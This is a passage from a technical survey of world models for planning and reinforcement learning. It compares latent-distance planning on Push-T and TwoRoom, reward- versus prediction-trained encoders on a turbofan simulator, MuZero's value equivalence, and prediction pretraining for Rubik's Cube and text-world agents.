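where n is the number of plans and d is the difference between a plan's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose four plans rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in the real world, and the latent distance ranks the same plans 2, 1, 4, 3. Every plan is off by one place, so Σd² = 4 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.6.

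The planner can tell the two good plans from the two bad ones, but its favourite is really the second best.

The planner can rank plans wrongly if the encoder stretches some real distances more than others or if the rollout ends in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues derive how much two plans' real distances from the goal must differ to guarantee the correct ranking. Suppose the encoder multiplies real distances by anything from 1 to 3, and the rollout shifts the predicted end state by at most 0.5 in latent space. A plan that ends at a real distance of 1 from the goal then has a latent distance of at most 3.5. A plan that ends at a real distance of 5 has a latent distance of at least 4.5, so the planner is certain to prefer the first. But a plan that ends at a real distance of 3 may have a latent distance of only 2.5, and the planner may wrongly choose it over the first. Choosing the better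 plan therefore gets harder as the search narrows to plans of similar quality.

Inverse-dynamics training raised the rank agreement from 0.280 to 0.420, possibly because the size of a step in latent space came to reflect the size of the action. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.03 in LeWM and 0.38 after inverse-dynamics training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't require this. A network could also recover the action from the direction of the latent step alone.

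### What rank agreement leaves unexplained

Rank agreement is consistent with the difference in planning success between LeWM and the other working models, but not with the differences among those others. The model with inverse dynamics alone has a rank agreement of 0.420 and succeeds 64.0% of the time, while DA-LeWM has 0.412 and succeeds 92.7% of the time. This 28.7-point difference is nearly two thirds of DA-LeWM's improvement over LeWM, and rank agreement, which is supposed to explain the improvement, does not increase with it.

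Part of the problem is that the Spearman correlation counts mistakes among bad plans as heavily as mistakes among good ones. With four plans numbered from best to worst, a latent order of 2, 1, 3, 4 has a correlation of 0.8 even though it puts the wrong plan first, while 1, 4, 3, 2 has a correlation of only 0.2 despite starting with the best plan.

Wang and colleagues also measured rank agreement during the search, where the plans matter more. Halfway through, it was 0.261 for inverse dynamics alone and 0.253 for DA-LeWM. Among the final 30 plans, it was close to zero for every model. The planner therefore has almost no useful guidance for its last refinements with any of the models, and rank agreement during the search doesn't separate inverse dynamics alone from DA-LeWM either.

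The measure of real distance may be misleading because it gives the block's angle very little weight. Wang and colleagues sum the squared differences in seven simulator coordinates without weighting them: the agent's position and velocity, and the block's position and angle. Positions run to hundreds of pixels, while an angle in radians never exceeds a few units. A test counts as a success only if the block's angle is within π/9 (20 degrees, or about 0.35 radians) of the goal. An angle error of that size adds only as much to the distance as a position error of about a third of a pixel, yet the test allows position errors of up to 20 pixels. If DA-LeWM's advantage is that it turns the block the right way, this measure would miss it almost completely. Repeating the analysis with the angle weighted to match the success rule would test this explanation.

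Chance in training is another possible explanation, since each model in the table comes from a single training run. When Wang and colleagues reduced the weight on DA-LeWM's goal loss from 0.1 to 0.03, success dropped from 92.7% to 63.3%. Either the goal loss matters a great deal, or success after such short training varies a lot from run to run.

### Why LeWM scores 90% in one study and 49% in another

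Wang and colleagues trained every model in their table from scratch for only one epoch, while Maes and colleagues trained their released models for ten. Cheung and He's baseline of 90% is the score of one of those released models before any extra training. The tests were nearly the same in both studies, with 50 episodes per seed, three seeds, goals about 25 steps away and the same search settings on Push-T.

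An independent result supports this explanation. You, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM themselves for ten epochs and measured a 91% success rate on Push-T, as reported in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*. Maes and colleagues had reported 96%, which Cheung and He reproduced with only one of their three planning seeds.

The range from 49.3% to 92.7% therefore describes models early in training. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, a much smaller lead over LeWM. The probe result still stands, and is in one respect more striking, because a linear probe could already recover the state with an R² of 0.90 from a model that failed half its tests but would probably have passed nine in ten with more of the same training.

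Longer training doesn't account for everything. On TwoRoom, the LeWM that Wang and colleagues trained themselves succeeded 98.0% of the time after a single epoch. They claim that DA-LeWM improves success there by nine points, but they are comparing its 96.0% after ten epochs with the 87% that Maes and colleagues published.

### Removing the regulariser

SIGReg, the loss term that keeps LeWM's latent states from collapsing, is necessary on most of these tasks. Wang and colleagues trained models for one epoch with and without it. The last column gives the success rate of random actions.

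| Task | With SIGReg | Without SIGReg | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 49.3% | 2.0% | 2% |
| Reacher | 82.0% | 10.7% | 10% |
| TwoRoom | 98.0% | 41.3% | 0% |
| Cube | 62.7% | 52.7% | 48% |

With SIGReg, the highest cost in a set of random plans is between 3 and 30 times the lowest. Without it, the ratio is about 1.005. The planner uses only the order of the costs, so a small ratio alone need not make it fail. But removing SIGReg also made the order unreliable, with rank agreement falling from 0.280 to 0.031 on Push-T and from 0.504 to 0.001 on Reacher.

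In TwoRoom without SIGReg, the agent still reaches the goal in 41.3% of tests, even though a rank agreement of 0.012 should make planning impossible. The model must retain some useful ordering that doesn't show up in random plans.

Cube shows a different limit of rank agreement as a measure. Most random plans never touch the cube, so they leave it in the same place and have the same real cost. In some sets, 63 of the 64 plans tied. Wang and colleagues therefore do not report rank agreement for this task.

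### Information that hardly affects the distance

A linear probe can read a fact accurately even when that fact barely affects the planner's distance, because the probe's weights are fitted to the fact. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its "metric leverage" and shows that it equals twice the variance along that direction. If the block's angle varies along one direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and other facts vary along theirs with a standard deviation of 1, the angle contributes a hundredth as much as each of them. A linear probe can still read the angle perfectly by multiplying that direction by ten, but the planner can't do this because its distance formula is fixed.

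SIGReg pushes all 192 directions in LeWM towards the same variance, which should prevent that imbalance but creates another. Five numbers describe the positions and the angle in Push-T. If five directions held them and all 192 had equal variance, those five would account for less than 3% of the average squared distance. The other 187 would account for the rest, and nothing in the training loss makes them track progress towards a goal.

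Hu and colleagues compared pairs of images to measure how well latent distance tracks the true difference in state. On Push-T, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13 for LeWM and 0.70 for DINO-WM, which uses a frozen pretrained encoder. On Cube, it was 0.00 for LeWM and 0.46 for DINO-WM. Probes could recover most of the state accurately from both models.

They then trained LeWM with an extra loss that makes latent distances correlate with true ones. With one of their two planners, success rose by 2.5 to 10.2 points on five tasks. They also gave other models the same information about the true state through an ordinary prediction loss, which made the state very easy to decode but improved planning less consistently. Since the information was the same, the difference comes from how the encoder arranged it.

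How well a model's distances agree with the true ones over all pairs of images does not fully predict planning success. In the published success rates that Wang and colleagues list, DINO-WM succeeds on Push-T 74% of the time and LeWM 96%, although DINO-WM's distances track the true ones far better. Because the goals are only 25 steps away, success probably depends on whether the distances are accurate near the goal.

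### Changing only the distance

You et al. found this pattern in TwoRoom. For positions within 12 pixels of one goal, latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the real path, but over all positions the correlation was −0.17. Some positions far from the goal had a lower cost than everything around them, and the agent got stuck at one of these in every failed test.

Their explanation is that the latent states lie on a curved surface, so two states can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like the ends of a bent strip of paper. They tested this by replacing the distance measure while keeping the encoder and predictor the same. They linked two latent states of training images only if each was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The new distance is the length of the shortest route through these links from a plan's predicted end state to the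 goal.

With goals 75 steps away in TwoRoom, replacing the straight-line cost with the route-based one raised success from 27% to 94.6%, without changing the model's predictions or latent states. Maes and colleagues had suspected that SIGReg left the latent states in TwoRoom poorly structured. The new result suggests that the structure was there but straight-line distance didn't capture it. This may also explain why Cheung and He found that cutting prediction error by 93% didn't improve planning in TwoRoom, since a more accurate forecast doesn't help if the planner scores it wrongly. To check this, You and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator, and the route-based cost still beat the straight-line one.

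On Push-T, the benefit of the new cost depends on how far away the goal is. At 100 steps, the longest distance tested, it raised success by 15 points, though the agent still often failed. At 25 steps, both costs succeeded more than 90% of the time. The curved surface therefore explains little about how a fully trained LeWM performs on the standard Push-T test.

Better prediction alone won't correct the distances in latent space. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that two models can both predict perfectly and still disagree about which of two goals is closer. Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) in latent space and the goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is closer. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three moves the first goal to (3, 0), which makes the second closer. The predictor can adjust to this change without losing accuracy. SIGReg resists stretching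 but still permits bending, which can also change distances.

Training an encoder for prediction can conflict with training it to represent distance. Destrade and colleagues first trained an encoder so that latent distance approximates the number of steps to a goal, then trained a predictor on its latent states. Their distance measure allows the way there and the way back to differ in length. In a room divided by a wall, planning succeeded in 96% of tests, compared with 89% for an encoder trained on prediction with variance terms. In unfamiliar mazes the figures were 63% and 54%, although with 80 tests a gap of that size could be chance. When they trained the encoder on distance and prediction together, success fell to 85% in the room and 43% in the mazes.

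## Turbofan maintenance and MuZero: what reward preserves and what prediction preserves

The extra losses that improved planning in Push-T trained the encoder to represent what matters for control. Reward can do this too, but researchers disagree about whether reward alone is enough to produce a good world model. Some argue that an agent trained to maximise reward forms a good internal model as a by-product, because it could not act well without one. Others argue that such an agent keeps only the information its policy needs, so a faithful model has to come from predicting observations.

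*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests both views on TurboSens, a simulator of a turbofan, the kind of jet engine that powers most airliners. The engine's true state has two hidden parts, wear and fouling. Wear drifts slowly. Fouling is a layer of dust and deposits on the components that masks the wear until the agent performs maintenance to clear it. The agent receives only noisy sensor readings, but the simulator exposes the true state, so a probe can test separately whether an encoder represents each part.

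Because they were trained differently, the two encoders captured different parts of the engine's condition, and neither captured all of it. One was trained with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy to earn more reward. It tracked the fouling, which the policy has to react to, and discarded the wear. The other, a JEPA, learned from the sensor readings without any reward. It recovered the wear better than the PPO encoder did but was insensitive to fouling.

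The JEPA result fits the bias toward slow features that Sobal and colleagues found, since wear builds up slowly while maintenance removes fouling suddenly. If the predictor receives maintenance times as input, fouling should become more predictable, and the encoder should be more likely to represent it.

The information PPO drops probably depends on what the agent can change. In TurboSens, maintenance clears the fouling. In the simulated engines of *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026), maintenance also restores some of the components' lost health. An agent that could repair wear, and lost reward when it repaired too late, would have a reason to track the wear.

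Predicting sensor readings doesn't guarantee a good estimate of wear either. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) warns that a model can forecast accurately from short-term regularities in the sensors without learning a state that corresponds to degradation. Its model reserves part of the latent state for degradation and trains that part with extra losses, including one for the engine's remaining useful life, which supplies information about the goal that forecasting alone doesn't.

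### Training the encoder first

In TurboSens, the two kinds of training worked well in sequence but not jointly. The successful method trains the encoder once as a JEPA, freezes it, and then trains a PPO policy on top of it for each task. On the default reward, this matched PPO trained end to end, and it recovered the engine's wear better. Two agents can therefore earn the same reward even though one has an encoder that represents the engine's state better, and an operator who looked only at reward would have no reason to choose the agent whose encoder could help predict a failure.

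The match in reward is puzzling because, if a good policy has to react to fouling and the frozen encoder is insensitive to it, a policy built on that encoder should do worse. Perhaps the encoder keeps a trace of fouling that a policy network can use but a simple probe can't detect, or perhaps the default reward depends less on fouling than the PPO encoder suggests. Artificially adding fouling and checking whether the policy changes its maintenance schedule would help decide between these explanations.

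### When two models are interchangeable

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model may safely leave out. Many planners work with a value function v, which assigns each state a number meant to represent the total reward still to come. They improve it by looking one step ahead in the model:

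new v(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The average runs over the actions that the policy might choose and the states that might follow. This is called the Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will do equally well with either model.

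Suppose an agent stands in a hallway, where it can take a prize worth 0.6 or walk through a door. The door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and each room has a left and a right exit. In both rooms the left exit pays 1 and the right exit pays nothing. With γ = 0.9, walking through the door is worth

0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0.9,

so the agent should leave the prize and then turn left.

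Another model merges the two rooms into a single state called "room". In this model the door is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the best plan is the same. The two models are value equivalent for every policy that acts the same way in both rooms and every value function that gives both rooms the same value. The merged model is perfect for this task, but it can't predict which colour the agent will see next, and a probe for the room's colour would do no better than chance.

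The merged model fails when the task changes. Suppose a reward of 1 is now behind the left exit in the red room and the right exit in the blue room. An agent that can tell the rooms apart always gets the reward, so the door is still worth 0.9. In the merged model, each exit gives 0.5 on average, so the door is worth only 0.45 and the agent wrongly takes the prize. Giving the model the new rewards doesn't help, because it has no separate states to attach them to.

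Grimm and colleagues also calculate how quickly this freedom disappears as the uses of a model multiply. For a world with S states, A actions and known rewards, they consider m independent policies and k independent value functions. The set of transition models that are value equivalent to the true one then has a dimension of at most

S × (S × A − m × k).

With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 free parameters. If the model must be value equivalent for four independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 200 remain free. With the same policies and ten independent value functions, none remain free, and only the true model qualifies.

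They also prove that fitting a model to the observed transitions may be the wrong way to find a good one. When a model is too small to describe the whole world, the version that makes the recorded data most likely may not be value equivalent, even though another version of the same size is. This gives a formal reason to expect objective mismatch. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents being able to ignore irrelevant parts of the environment as an advantage. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that only has to maximise reward may not need to predict future observations accurately.

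### Keeping only what a task needs

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aims for a latent state that contains everything a task requires and nothing else, partly because irrelevant details can make a policy more likely to fail when its surroundings change. The method treats the world as a set of separate factors and keeps those that directly affect the reward, as well as those that influence these factors one step earlier.

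The definition's single step is too short if taken literally. Suppose friction heats an engine, heat causes breakdowns, and breakdowns reduce the reward. The definition keeps breakdowns and heat but drops friction, even though friction would be useful to an agent planning several steps ahead.

Their method applies the definition indirectly. It starts from the latent state of DreamerV3, which still learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, and multiplies each number in it by a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training favours weights that let the model predict the reward, and penalises every number that the weights let through. The policy receives only the weighted state. Prediction therefore supplies a broad set of features, and reward selects a few of them. When the agent moves to another task, the latent state can grow and the agent learns a new set of weights, so a feature that one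 task ignored may still be available for the next. The TurboSens recipe also uses prediction first and reward afterwards, but it freezes the encoder, while Feng and colleagues continue to adjust theirs.

### MuZero away from its own policy

MuZero is the best-known agent that plans with this kind of task-specific model. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. Given a latent state and an action, its model predicts the next latent state and the reward, but it doesn't learn to predict the next position or image. The model also estimates the value of the next latent state and the actions MuZero would choose there. MuZero uses the model to run a tree search that explores promising sequences of actions more deeply than others. The predicted actions, called the policy prior, guide the search.

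In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether such a model is value equivalent. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the sum of discounted rewards that the model predicted with the sum from the real game.

They began with the agents' own behaviour, which had produced the training data. The model's totals were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizons covered in training, which were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy it was trained on.

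He and colleagues next examined every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. This matters for learning because a better policy is one the agent doesn't follow yet. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

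The last experiment tested the model as a planning tool. He and colleagues removed the value network from the search, so that only the model's predicted rewards could identify a good plan, and ran the search with and without the policy prior. For comparison, they ran the same search with the real game in place of the model.

| Game | Search without the policy prior | Search with the policy prior |
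|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the real game | Better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

The policy prior appears to help partly by keeping the search among actions that the model can evaluate. In Cart Pole, value errors were smaller for the plans that the search considered with the prior than for those it considered without it. He et al. speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by providing a richer way to compute values and policies, and only secondarily by helping it find better plans.

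These results show that training on rewards and values along one agent's path does not produce a model that is value equivalent for many policies. They don't count against value equivalence as a principle, since MuZero's model failed to achieve it. Training on reward may not be the only cause of this failure. The five Pong models that Lu and colleagues froze also failed when a new policy took over, and some of them learn to predict images. He and colleagues did not test models with other training losses, though they suspect a loss that makes the model predict more would generalise better when data are scarce.

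A researcher who checks only a model's rewards and values could miss some of these problems. Vakalis (2026) points out in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* that this common evaluation can leave errors in the latent rollouts unmeasured, even when they affect planning.

### What competence at many goals implies

The case that reward is enough is much stronger when an agent must succeed at many tasks. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does reasonably well on a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The proof does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

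The environment must have a finite number of states and rules that never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also have at least two actions and see the full state. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or choices between such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short of an optimal agent. With δ = 0.5, for example, it achieves every goal at least half as often as an optimal agent would.

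The proof infers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, an action might open a stuck valve with probability 0.7. The agent is given two goals, opening the valve at most k times in 100 attempts or opening it more than k times, and its first move commits it to one. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. The value of k at which it switches, close to 70, reveals the probability. Repeating this for other actions and outcomes yields a complete model of the environment from the agent's behaviour alone.

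If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error of the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| Depth, n | Failure rate, δ | True probability, P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The third row shows that greater depth can offset a high failure rate. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability of the rare event, so an agent could pass the test without representing that the event can happen.

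Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy gives no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed at once, but not how likely any action is to succeed.

They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

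The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the agent uses this information to plan. Nor does it prove that a probe could read the information from the agent's activations. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history.

### Working backwards from action values

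*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent's action values instead of its choices. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Ordinary value learning adjusts Q until it satisfies the Bellman equation for a given world. The paper's method, P-learning, keeps Q fixed and adjusts a world model until the two together satisfy the equation.

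With a single goal, several models may fit the values equally well. In a maze where only the goal gives a reward, the value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the goal. With γ = 0.9, any two squares three steps from the goal have the same value, 0.729. The action values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of the two squares it leads to. A second goal, one step from the first square and five from the other, distinguishes them, because their values for that goal are 0.9 and about 0.59.

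The number of goals needed depends mainly on whether the world involves chance. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without chance, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The maze is an exception because its reward gives many squares the same value, and adding a small random reward to each square would remove the ties.

Chance makes the problem harder because different combinations of next states can have the same average value. Suppose three possible next states are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the average value after an action is 1, the action may always lead to the middle state, or it may lead to each of the other two half the time. In general, the agent needs as many goals as there are states, with rewards that vary independently enough to tell every combination apart. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct worlds that can't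 be identified using any single reward function, even with the action values for every policy and discount rate.

Trained agents needed surprisingly few goals. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough when nothing was random, but agents needed 4 with random gusts of wind and 20 with random teleporting. In Reacher, a two-link arm, the agent learned only to bring its fingertip to four positions. The model recovered from its action values had a normalised squared error of 0.00012. That figure alone isn't conclusive, because the arm moves little in one step and a forecast of no movement might also score well. But Letcher and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, and these were close to optimal in the real task. The new policies could even bring the joints to a chosen speed, although none of the original rewards depended on speed. The original agent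 had to account for speed because it affects where the fingertip will go.

The action values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, so it is surprising that they yielded such an accurate model. One possible explanation is that P-learning needs the values to be consistent from one step to the next, so an error that neighbouring states share does little harm.

The recovery procedure might also contribute some of the accuracy. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, Letcher and colleagues compared models recovered from two agents, one trained on positions and the other on speeds. The models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can learn similar models. But it also means the models share most of their errors, which may come from the common network design, learning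 method or recovery procedure. Reacher provides better evidence that the agent itself matters. The recovery procedure stayed the same across networks of different sizes, and agents that earned more reward tended to yield models with less error (rank correlation −0.98).

### One task or many

Neither theorem contradicts value equivalence, because both require the agent to handle enough different goals to rule out the simpler models. In the hallway example, an agent with only the first task can safely merge the two rooms, but one that must sometimes leave by a different exit in each room has to keep them separate. Grimm and colleagues' count of free dimensions describes the same process, in which each independent value function rules out some models that would otherwise be good enough.

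He and colleagues studied agents that each learned to maximise one game's score, so neither theorem implies that the agents' models should work for other policies. The theorems apply even less to TurboSens, because its wear and fouling are hidden and both proofs assume that the agent sees the full state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. PPO also doesn't normally learn the action values that P-learning needs. It would therefore take an experiment to find out whether a wider range of rewards would make the PPO encoder keep track of wear. One could train it on several maintenance tasks at once, including some where the best decision depends on wear, and repeat the probe.

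## Training agents to predict before they learn to act: Rubik's Cube and text worlds

In TurboSens, an agent whose encoder had first learned to predict earned as much reward as one trained on reward from the start, but no more. Other researchers have trained transformers and language models to predict before training them to act, hoping for a larger benefit. An agent that can already predict what its actions do should learn more easily which ones to choose.

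### A network that tracks the cube

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has 24 coloured squares, and the 3×3×3, which has 54. The network receives the colours of a scrambled cube, followed by the moves of a shortest solution, and learns to predict the next move. It never receives the colours after a move, so it has to infer them, much as Othello-GPT had to infer the board.

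Some networks first went through a pretraining stage. They read a scrambled cube and a series of random moves, and after each move they had to name the colour of every square. For a cube with P squares, the loss after t moves is

L = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p(true colour of square i after t moves).

The researchers then discarded the output layers for colours and trained the rest of the network on solutions. Another group of networks learned moves and colours together, from the same solutions as the ordinary networks. Finally, the researchers trained some networks of each kind further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at a problem and makes the more successful ones more likely. The reward was 1 if an attempt solved the cube and 0 otherwise.

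This pretraining differs from predicting observations because the simulator supplies the complete state as the correct answer. The study therefore tests whether a better representation helps an agent, not whether prediction produces that representation. The output layers for colours are linear decoders, like the probes the researchers used later, so the pretraining directly optimises for higher probe accuracy.

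In an experiment with only brief training on solutions, average probe accuracy on the 2×2×2 networks rose from 39% without pretraining to 75% after five passes through an eighth of the pretraining data. On the 3×3×3 cube, accuracy without pretraining was already 56%. This higher baseline may come partly from squares that don't move, since one turn moves 20 of the 54 squares on the 3×3×3 cube but half the squares on the 2×2×2.

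Gupta and colleagues also edited the networks' representation of the cube. They changed the activations to represent another cube that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with the original, then checked whether the network's top-ranked move was good for the new cube. The edit succeeded more often in the networks trained on cube states. Like the Othello edits, this is a demanding test, but it depends on the probes, which supply the directions for the edit. If a probe fits an ordinary network poorly, the edit will be poor too, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that the network relies less on its representation of the cube.

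### What the better representation was worth

The table gives the share of 3×3×3 cubes solved with at most three moves more than necessary, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Half the solutions | All the solutions | Half, then GRPO on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Cube states first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Both together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

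Learning cube states added 9 to 11 points before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then added 2.2 points to the ordinary networks, 4.4 to the pretrained ones and 3.9 to those trained on both together. Relative to each group's starting score, these gains are 15%, 19% and 15%, so most of the benefit of learning the states came before GRPO.

To see how the gain related to representation quality, the researchers trained 41 networks for each cube size, varying the amount of pretraining but keeping the later stages the same. For both sizes, the test cubes were at most 11 moves from solved. The correlation between probe accuracy and the improvement from GRPO was 0.80 on the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 on the 3×3×3. Without the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84.

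Those two high correlations describe effects of very different size. On the 2×2×2 cube, the average improvement rose from 0.6 points in the group with the lowest probe accuracy to 23.9 in the group with the highest. Without pretraining, the network solved almost no cubes, so GRPO had almost no successful attempts to reinforce. On the 3×3×3 cube, the lowest group improved by 5.6 points, the next by 4.7 and the highest by 6.0. The network with no pretraining went from 12.1% to 18.5%, a gain of 6.4 points, while the one with the most pretraining went from 38.3% to 44.4%, a gain of 6.1. Probe accuracy on the larger cube predicts the network's final accuracy very well (the correlation is 0.98) but only weakly predicts how much the network will learn from reward.

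The 41-network experiment doesn't separate representation quality from extra training. Pretraining was added to the rest of the training, so networks with higher probe accuracy had also seen more cubes and received more updates. Joint training used the same solutions as ordinary training and still did much better on the 3×3×3 cube, so additional data can't explain that result. On the 2×2×2 cube, after GRPO, ordinary networks found a shortest solution 8.0% of the time, jointly trained ones 10.4% and pretrained ones 18.8%. Only the pretrained networks had seen extra data, which may explain some of their advantage.

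In the other comparison, pretraining and training on solutions shared a fixed pool of data. With five passes through the data, accuracy was highest when an eighth of the pool went to cube states, and it fell when that share grew. A little state prediction therefore helped more than the solution training it replaced. This result doesn't show whether the network benefited from the correct states or from some other effect of the extra task. Pretraining a second network for just as long on the wrong cube states would be a cleaner control.

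*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) has a similar problem with language-model agents. It presents learning how actions change the world as key to later reinforcement learning, based partly on a test that masks the observations and predictions in the training text. But masking removes both the correct content and the practice of predicting, so the test can't separate their effects.

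### The wrong observation as a control

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the missing control experiment for text worlds. Their main test world is ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent types commands, such as one to heat an apple in the microwave, and reads what happens. They studied a training method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026). A language model reads the history and an action, reasons about the action's effect and predicts the next observation. A second model converts the predicted and actual observations into vectors, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the vectors are similar enough.

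The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The first used the true next observation as the prediction target. The second used an observation from a different training example, which looked realistic but didn't follow from the action. For the third, a coin flip determined the reward, regardless of the prediction. None received a reward for completing a household task. The agents then attempted each task 64 times, choosing from a list of permitted actions.

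| Training | Correct predictions | Single attempts that succeed | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Steps with a failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

Training on the true target raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points over no training. The coin-flip target alone accounted for 18.9 of those points, a consistent but wrong target added 4.1, and the correct content added the last 2.75. When agents had 64 attempts at each task, the coin-flip agent solved the most tasks.

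Che and colleagues write these differences with percent signs, but they are percentage points. The mismatch lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8 points, from 57.0% to 27.3%. They found the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a text world of elementary science tasks, and with a different training method, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has read the target observation. Across the three settings, the mismatch lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 points and single-attempt success by 0.51 to 2.75 points.

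The smallest of those differences, 0.51 points, comes from ScienceWorld, where the untrained agent succeeded in 0.73% of attempts, the agent with mismatched targets in 1.14% and the agent with true targets in 1.65%. The mismatch therefore removed more than half of the improvement. Scores this low can't support much of a conclusion either way, but the evidence from ALFWorld is much stronger.

Even there, training on true observations raised prediction accuracy by only 11 points over the untrained model, and the coin flip raised it by 7. The results show that making an agent's predictions much worse does little harm to its actions, but they are weaker evidence about whether a large improvement in prediction would help. The original study also reports that combining the method with reinforcement learning on task success beat that reinforcement learning alone by 6.9 points on ALFWorld. Che and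 colleagues didn't test the combination, so their control doesn't settle that claim.

### What the training taught instead

Che and colleagues think the training changed how the agents choose actions. The trained agents more often compared alternatives and mentioned objects they had already seen. They also spent far fewer steps in loops, down from 24.7% of steps to between 1.9% and 3.3% with the three reward-based methods. In one episode, the agent with mismatched targets wrongly predicted that the microwave wouldn't heat its apple, considered the stove, then used the microwave anyway and completed the task.

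Some of this evidence is weak. The share of steps in which an agent proposed an action and then dropped it rose from 6.0% to at most 11.7% (from 18 to 35 of the 300 steps examined in each condition). A language model identified these cases, and a separate check confirmed only 40 of 60.

The drop in failed actions is much larger, from 63% of steps to between 14% and 20%. These include commands the program can't parse and commands that can't be carried out in the current situation. The prediction task and the household task both require the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, so practice on the first may have taught it the format needed for the second. Che and colleagues don't report the two kinds of failure separately, though doing so would help test this simpler explanation. They also don't establish why a coin-flip reward should teach the model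 anything, though they cite earlier work in which uninformative rewards improved reasoning scores.

Without a list of permitted actions, training on true observations gave worse results than training on wrong ones. The agent trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, versus 14.5% for the mismatched version and 14.3% for the coin-flip version, and more of its actions failed. But with the teacher-based method, true and mismatched targets gave nearly the same results (4.8% and 4.9%), so correct predictions don't seem to make agents worse in general.

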